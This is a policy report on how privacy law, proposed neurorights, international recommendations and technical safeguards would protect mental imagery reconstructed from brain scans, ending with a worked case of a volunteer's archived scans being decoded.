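**Small organisations.** California's privacy act applies to a business only if it has annual revenue above about $25 million, trades or shares the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing data. Vermont's will apply to companies that process the sensitive data of at least 3,000 people. Imagery decoding would probably involve too few people to meet these thresholds, because scanning 3,000 people for an hour each would cost about $2.5 million at the Minnesota centre's 3-tesla rate for outside users. A specialist firm that decoded the scans of 50 people for lawyers would be exempt from both acts unless it met another of their criteria. Connecticut has removed its minimum for companies that process sensitive data, an approach that suits brain scanning much better.

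**Research.** California's privacy act generally covers only for-profit businesses, so it doesn't apply to most universities. Vermont's act exempts some research data. The GDPR lets researchers reuse data for new studies more freely than companies can, subject to safeguards, and refuse a deletion request that would seriously impair the research. These exemptions keep useful archives open, but they also cover the most revealing data, because most recordings that could be used in an imagery decoder are research scans.

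**De-identified data.** California's act does not apply to information that nobody could reasonably link to a particular consumer. A scan with the face removed may not meet that test, because software can still match some defaced scans to photographs. Under HIPAA, a hospital can treat a record as de-identified after removing 18 kinds of identifier, including full-face photographs and comparable images, as long as it doesn't know that the remaining information could identify the patient. A brain's pattern of connections is not explicitly on the list.

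European judges ruled in 2025 that data with names removed may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. A laboratory that received brain scans without names could therefore argue that the GDPR did not apply to it. California's privacy law does not cover information that a business reasonably believes a person has lawfully made public, which might include scans that a volunteer agreed to publish in an open archive.

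**Data from other sources.** A company might infer what someone was picturing from their eye movements and recent searches. California's rules on neural data would not apply in consumer or workplace settings, because the inference was not based on nervous system data. General privacy rules would still cover it. Delaware's inference rule would add protection only if the result revealed a listed category such as health, so an inferred daydream about a colleague might get no extra protection.

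**Government.** The state privacy acts mainly regulate companies, and Vermont's has exceptions for complying with subpoenas and investigations. Police in the United States would face constitutional limits. The Fifth Amendment stops the government from forcing people to testify against themselves, but in 1966 the Supreme Court held that it does not cover physical evidence such as a blood sample. A brain scan measures the body, as a blood test does, but a picture decoded from it resembles testimony because it is supposed to show what is in the mind. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the Fifth Amendment covers such evidence. In the EU, a separate directive lets police process special categories of data only when strictly necessary, and national security falls outside EU data protection law.

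### Enforcement

*Girardi v. Emotiv* is the clearest known example of a court enforcing protection specific to the brain. Emotiv only had to delete Girardi's data, but he won without proving that anyone had misused his recordings. Chile's constitution let him go straight to an appeal court, as an ordinary customer also could.

Most US states leave enforcement to officials. In Vermont, only the attorney general will be able to enforce the state's privacy act, and until mid-2029 the office may give companies 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The legislature has said it will consider letting individuals sue if the attorney general lacks the money to enforce the act. In California, the attorney general shares enforcement with a specialised privacy agency, which must start administrative proceedings within five years of a violation, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.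 Five years could be too short if a company kept scans and decoded them secretly, although each new use of the scans might count as a new violation.

The penalties vary widely. Under the GDPR, regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and individuals can claim compensation. California's workplace ban carries a penalty of up to $500 per violation, which is less than an outside customer pays to rent a scanner for an hour. The ban does not specify whether scanning one worker ten times counts as one violation or ten. The labor commissioner and public prosecutors can also ask a court to stop the practice, which would probably worry a large employer more than the fine.

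People can complain only about decoding they know about. Delaware and Vermont will make it easier to find out by letting people ask a company for the inferences it has drawn about them, which should include decoded pictures. But someone whose old scans have passed through an archive to a company she has never heard of would not know which company to ask.

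## What further protections have been proposed, and how well would they cover imagery?

Existing law protects raw brain scans better than it protects trained decoders or the pictures they produce. Lawyers, ethicists and international bodies have proposed ways to close this gap, from new human rights to software that decodes nothing until its user unlocks it. UNESCO, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's ethics advisers have all published texts on the subject since November 2025, none of them legally binding.

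### New human rights

Neurorights are proposed rights, or new readings of existing rights, that protect the brain and mind. Ienca and Andorno introduced the term in 2017, after comparing trends in neurotechnology with international human rights texts. They concluded that existing rights were necessary but might not be enough, and proposed four more:

- **Cognitive liberty** would let people use neurotechnology or refuse it.
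- **Mental privacy** would protect people against unconsented access to information about their minds, and against unauthorised collection of the data it comes from.
- **Mental integrity** would protect people against intrusions that harm them by altering their brain activity.
- **Psychological continuity** would protect people against changes to their mind that they may not notice. Mostajo-Radji (2023), in *A Latin American perspective on neurodiplomacy*, gives the example of marketing that steers someone's behaviour and preferences.

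An imagery decoder reads brain activity without altering it, so mental privacy is the most relevant of the proposed rights, along with cognitive liberty if someone is pressured to accept a scan. Ienca writes in *On Neurorights* that mental privacy would also cover inferences from proxy data, such as behaviour. That makes it broader than most US state laws on neural data.

Ienca and Andorno also argued that their four rights meet the tests that the legal scholar Philip Alston proposed for any new human right. In Mostajo-Radji's summary, a new right should have fundamental social value, fit with existing human rights law, be precise enough to create rights and duties, and be likely to win international agreement.

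Precision is the hardest requirement for protections covering imagery to meet. A right to mental privacy would clearly forbid police from secretly decoding what a suspect imagined, but it would not settle whether a volunteer's consent to vision research covers imagery decoding, or whether a university must delete a decoder when the volunteer withdraws.

Later in 2017 a group of 25 researchers, including Rafael Yuste and Sara Goering, published a more practical proposal in *Nature*. They called for international treaties to protect neurorights, and identified four areas of concern: privacy and consent, agency and identity, the enhancement of mental abilities, and bias. They wanted neural data to stay private unless people opted in to sharing it. The consent procedure would specify who would use the data, for what purposes and for how long.

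They also wanted strict rules on selling neural data or transferring it commercially, because data from people who agreed to share could allow good guesses about people who did not. Decoders that work on new people have since made that concern more concrete.

*On Neurorights* says the *Nature* article greatly influenced Chile's reforms. But Chile's experience shows that much work remains after a country recognises a right. According to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*, a bill with detailed rules had passed the Senate but was still before the Chamber of Deputies in April 2026. Chilean courts can provide remedies after a dispute, but it is unclear which regulator should check software that infers mental states before anyone uses it on consumers.

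Advocates sometimes overstate the urgency. In *Mental privacy*, Szoszkiewicz and Yuste write that high-resolution brain imaging "enables effective decoding" of mental imagery. "Effective" is generous, since the imagery results come from a few volunteers who mostly recalled memorised items. The case for a new right doesn't depend on this claim, because treaties take years to negotiate and should outlast current decoders.

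### The argument that existing rights are enough

Many critics of neurorights want the same protection but think the law already provides it. International human rights law protects private life and freedom of thought in broad terms, and courts can apply those rights now. Negotiating a new right would take years, and asking for one may imply that existing rights do not cover the mind, which a company could then argue in court.

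Some Chilean lawyers take this view. J. Carlos Lara Gálvez, who directs the digital rights group Derechos Digitales, told JMIR that the country's legal experts are divided and that some doubt such changes "are needed at all". Danielle Zaror Miralles, a law professor at the University of Chile, objected that the reform assumed brain data previously had no legal protection.

*Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* says the debate over new rights appears to be ending. It cites reports for the UN Human Rights Council and from the European Parliament's research service that found no evident need for such rights, and notes that the Neurorights Foundation has removed a mission statement calling for them from its website. The removal is weak evidence of a change of mind, but the foundation's outside general counsel, Jared Genser, now makes a proposal that needs no new human right. He recommends treating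 neural data, and inferences from it, as sensitive data from the start, according to LaCasse in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*.

*Integrating mental privacy within data protection laws* recommends statutes written specifically for brain data, like those that protect genetic information. It rejects both creating a new human right and relying solely on general privacy law.

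Statutes seem the most useful approach for imagery, because most of the unanswered questions are detailed ones about consent, trained decoders and false pictures. A statute can settle these, while a treaty would probably leave them to each country. Human rights would still matter where statutes don't apply, for example to intelligence agencies, which often fall outside data protection law, but the right to freedom of thought already covers many of these cases.

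Such statutes may become more uniform across U.S. states. Nita Farahany chairs a study committee on mental privacy for the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws that states can adopt. According to The Record's *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech*, she is leading work on a proposal for how states should regulate neural privacy.

### International recommendations

UNESCO's 194 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025, after two years of consultation and negotiation. It covers neural data and other data that can be used to infer mental states, such as eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance. It would therefore cover inferences about imagery whether they came from a brain scanner or smart glasses.

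UNESCO asks governments to require an explicit opt-in or a legal basis before anyone collects, processes, modifies or shares such data, except in life-threatening emergencies. It also asks them to prevent unlawful surveillance of mental states and to encourage manufacturers to build in privacy protections by default. At work, it would allow neurotechnology only if workers had a say in the decision and each person opted in. This is weaker than California's workplace ban, which has no exception for employees who agree.

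UNESCO's framework recommends that states prohibit the use of neurotechnology for marketing during sleep, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*. Such a ban would give dreams a little specific protection, but it would not stop a researcher or a spouse from decoding them.

A serious weakness of the opt-in rule is that researchers or police would not need a person's agreement if a national law gave them a legal basis for decoding. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts* (2026) points out that even consent may not be enough when a technology produces probabilistic inferences that people may not fully understand or control. Reconstructed images are a clear example, because the image generator invents some of the details.

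The recommendation could still lead to binding rules. Inside Privacy says that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on artificial intelligence partly inspired the EU's AI Act, and that the new recommendation might also influence cases under existing privacy laws.

In October 2026 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, published *Neurodata governance*, which includes a study of 16 neurotechnology firms in six countries. LaCasse reports that the firms generally sort their data into physiological data, non-physiological data, "inferred data" and ancillary data such as device metadata. Inferred data includes a model's inferences about a person's emotions, so a decoded picture would presumably count as inferred data too.

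The OECD recommends that governments clarify how the law classifies neurodata and which organisation is responsible for it at each stage. It also recommends common standards, secure ways to share data and more international cooperation. Christina Michelakaki, an OECD analyst, said that "a one-size-fits-all approach isn't likely to be effective" because firms use data so differently.

The OECD's approach would help most when scans pass between organisations, because volunteers often can't tell who is responsible for the scans. But the recommendations LaCasse describes don't limit what anyone may decode. Genser highlighted another finding, that almost none of the 16 firms reported contact with data protection authorities, although they did deal with medical device regulators. Device regulators mainly check whether a product is safe and works, so there may be nobody checking what a firm later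 infers from its recordings.

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, published a statement on 8 September 2026. The group argues in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* that rules on individuals' data are too narrow. It wants governments to look at whole "neuro-AI infrastructures", which include devices, data pipelines, trained models, cloud services and business practices.

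ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists the group's five recommendations:

- Define and strengthen protection for neurodata, and for inferences from it, under EU data protection law.
- Make the responsible development of brain foundation models possible.
- Protect people against disproportionate control when others use such data or inferences in decisions with serious consequences.
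- Build public-interest capacity in Europe to govern these infrastructures.
- Assess how well existing EU rules on neuro-AI work.

The group's approach suits imagery because it covers trained models, which existing laws rarely mention. A regulator could ask who holds a decoder, whose scans trained it and who may run it, even if no single scan identified anyone. But an infrastructure has many parts and owners, so it may be hard to tell who has broken a rule. The statement acknowledges that many of the capabilities it discusses are unevenly developed, and says that governance should be proportionate to present and plausible future abilities.

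The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has been preparing more detailed guidance. Its *Draft Guidelines on Data Protection in the context of neurosciences* (2025) lists fMRI as a source of neural data and defines mental privacy to include mental content inferred from neural data or behaviour. The draft would allow organisations to process neural data only for a specific purpose defined in advance.

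The October 2025 draft guidelines come closest to addressing the reuse of old scans, with a planned section on secondary use and renewed consent. The guidelines would interpret Convention 108, a binding data protection treaty, so they could influence how courts and regulators apply it. But the draft still contained basic unresolved questions, including whether to limit the guidelines to health care and research and whether all neural data should count as sensitive.

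### Regulating the data or regulating its use

Most of the new state laws in the US protect neural data as a category. These laws apply as soon as someone measures a person's nervous system, whatever they plan to do with the measurements. Critics think the law should instead regulate what people infer about the mind and how they use those inferences, whatever data they draw on.

In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, the privacy scholar Solove (2026) argues that protecting neural data is necessary but far from sufficient, because other data can reveal so much about mental activity. Solove also considers many definitions of neural data too narrow because they cover only the central nervous system, as does the one in EBRAINS's guide.

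The narrow definitions matter little for imagery, because decoders of imagined pictures use brain recordings. The second criticism matters more. In 2014 the psychologists Bruno Laeng and Unni Sulutvedt found that people's pupils narrowed when they imagined bright scenes and widened when they imagined dark ones. A camera can measure this without recording brain activity, so an outsider can learn something about an imagined picture from ordinary video, though far less than from a reconstruction.

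Organisations can also combine data sources. DWW's *Beyond Classification* warns that heart-rate variability could support inferences about mental states, or add to what neural data reveals, without falling under a definition of neural data like California's. Pintarelli and Oxley (2025), in *Beyond neural data*, also want protection against inferences about people's minds and health, whatever technology is used. Thomas Oxley runs Synchron, which makes brain implants, and may prefer rules that don't single out its products, but others without this interest have reached the same conclusion.

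José M. Muñoz, a faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues for rules based on use in *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (The Transmitter, 2026). He believes such rules would protect basic researchers and the people whose data they study "without freezing science". He has also supported protecting brain data by contributing to a legal brief for Guido Girardi in the Chilean case against Emotiv. Girardi's complaint was partly about how the company might reuse his recordings.

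Researchers have reason to prefer a rule on how neural data is used. A strict rule for all neural data could place the same restrictions on a laboratory studying how the visual cortex responds to stripes and a company decoding sexual fantasies. A rule on use would let the laboratory continue but require the company to stop or get specific consent.

But a ban on collection is easier to enforce than a limit on use. Scanning someone is hard to hide, whereas anyone with a computer can quietly run a decoder on a stored scan. If inspectors found employees' brain scans on a company's server, the scans would be evidence that it had broken a ban on collection. To prove that it had broken a limit on use, they would have to find out what its software had done with the scans. A company could also describe almost any decoding as research or quality control.

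A ban on collecting brain data cannot apply to scans that patients need or volunteers want to give, and it does nothing about scans that already exist. It would also become harder to enforce if cheap headsets could record enough data for decoding.

For imagery, it makes sense to restrict the collection of brain scans in some settings and their use in others. Employers and insurers rarely have a good reason to scan anyone's brain, so the law can forbid them to collect or buy scans. Hospitals and universities do have good reasons, so they need a rule on use. That rule could forbid anyone to try to reconstruct what a person imagined, from any kind of data, without that person's specific agreement. It would leave most neuroscience alone, and it would cover a decoder built entirely from other people's scans.

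### Protection built into the technology

Engineers can also limit what anyone is able to decode, for example by processing recordings on the device that makes them. A headset could convert brain signals into a command such as "next page", send only the command to a phone and erase the recording. In a hospital, the scanner's own computer could run the test in which patients imagine playing tennis and save only a yes or no, so that someone who later broke into the records would find no scan to decode.

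This works well when the device has one simple job. It doesn't suit research that needs the recordings, and the manufacturer could use a software update to change what the device sends. A related method, federated learning, trains a shared model at several sites without moving the scans between them. It protects the people who supply the training data, but not the people the finished decoder is later used on.

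A second method is to store only what a task needs. A study of seen pictures produces a continuous recording, which researchers commonly break down, for each voxel, like this:

y(t) = β₁h(t − t₁) + β₂h(t − t₂) + … + e(t)

- y(t) is the voxel's reading at time t.
- t₁, t₂ and so on are the moments when pictures appeared.
- h is the typical rise and fall of blood oxygen after a picture.
- β₁, β₂ and so on measure how strongly the voxel responded to each picture.
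- e(t) is everything else, including noise and activity from unrelated thoughts.

Decoders for seen pictures usually train on the β values, so an archive could keep those, delete the continuous recording and release no resting scans. This would remove most activity from daydreams, because daydreams are not timed to the pictures. A stray thought that coincided with a picture could still slightly change its β value.

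Once the raw recording is deleted, nobody can re-estimate the responses with a better method. The β values that remain are still enough to train a decoder for that person, which someone could then use on a later scan. Storing less therefore protects what volunteers imagined during the study better than what they imagine afterwards.

A third method is to build a decoder that works only when its user unlocks it. Erin Kunz, Frank Willett and colleagues at Stanford University tested this in 2025, in the same study of inner speech in which a decoder sometimes picked up silent counting. The four participants had paralysis and electrodes implanted in the part of the brain that controls movement. When they imagined saying sentences, the decoder got up to 74% of the words right from a vocabulary of 125,000.

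The researchers tried two safeguards. For devices that decode attempted speech, they trained the decoder to treat inner speech as silence. For devices that decode inner speech, they kept the decoder locked until the user imagined saying "chitty chitty bang bang", which people rarely think by accident. The system recognised this password with more than 98% accuracy.

The result is promising for assistive devices, but it came from decoding speech with implants, not pictures with fMRI. A lock would matter even more for imagery, because brain activity may not show whether someone means to share a picture. People could unlock the decoder with a different kind of mental act, such as imagining a movement.

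A lock on a device that people wore all day would have to be extremely reliable. If it checked for the password every five seconds and opened by mistake once in 1,000 checks, it would make 11,520 checks over 16 waking hours and open by mistake about 12 times. Each mistake could expose a private picture, whereas failing to recognise a real password would only force the user to try again. Designers should therefore report the two kinds of error separately, and accept more failures to open to get fewer mistaken openings.

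### One stored scan under each proposal

Suppose a woman volunteers for a study of how the brain responds to photographs. She agrees that other scientists may use her scans for research on vision, and the university puts them in an archive without her name. The files include resting scans, recorded while her mind wandered. Years later, a company that had no part in the study downloads the files. It trains a decoder on the scans of her looking at photographs, then runs it on the resting scans to reconstruct what she was imagining.

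Current decoders would almost certainly produce guesswork, but better ones might not. The woman would have no way of knowing that anyone had tried. The table assumes that each proposal had become law or standard practice before the company acted.

| Proposal | What it would forbid or prevent | What it would allow | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ienca and Andorno's right to mental privacy | Decoding her imagery without consent | The original study | Whether her old consent was broad enough |
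| The Yuste group's consent rules | Use by anyone, or for any purpose, that she had not agreed to | Sharing she had opted in to | Copies released before the rules existed |
| UNESCO's recommendation | Decoding without an opt-in or a legal basis | Decoding under a national research law | Whether that law protects imagery |
| The OECD's recommendations | Nothing directly | Sharing through secure systems, with clear responsibilities | Whether anyone should decode imagery at all |
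| The European Group's advice | Unjustified inferences from her scans, if EU law adopted the advice | Pooling scans to train brain foundation models | Companies beyond the reach of EU law |
| The Council of Europe's draft | Reuse for a purpose incompatible with the study | Compatible research | Scans that count as truly anonymous |
| A ban on collecting neural data without consent | Nothing, because she agreed to the scan | The original study | Everything the company did later |
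| A rule on decoding imagery | The reconstruction, unless she specifically agreed | Other research on the same scans | Decoding that nobody detects |
| Processing on the device | The download, if the scans never left the university | Sharing results instead of scans | Research that needs the scans themselves |
| Storing only responses to pictures | Most decoding of her daydreams | Training a decoder for her | Use of that decoder on her later scans |
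| A locked decoder | Nothing, because the company built its own | Decoding she unlocks herself | Any decoder without a lock |

Critics who think existing rights suffice would leave the case to present law, under which much depends on whether the company could identify her. The same question matters for proposals that work through data protection law. The company might not know who she is, but the daydream is hers even if her name isn't on the file, and a picture showing her home or her partner might identify her. A rule on decoding imagery should therefore also apply to scans with no name attached.

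The MIRAGE team's call for informed consent would help only if the consent clearly covered decoding as well as scanning. The UN Secretary-General's recommendations on justice would matter only if police obtained the picture.

The locked decoder would not protect imagined pictures in brain scans at all, because anyone with the raw recording can write software that ignores the password. It does protect users from their own device, so it may be the best safeguard for someone who uses a communication device.

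The most reliable protection would have been for the university not to release the resting scans. Researchers who needed them could use a secure platform that logged the software they ran. The log would also make a rule on decoding much easier to enforce, because an inspector could see whether someone had run an imagery decoder on her files.
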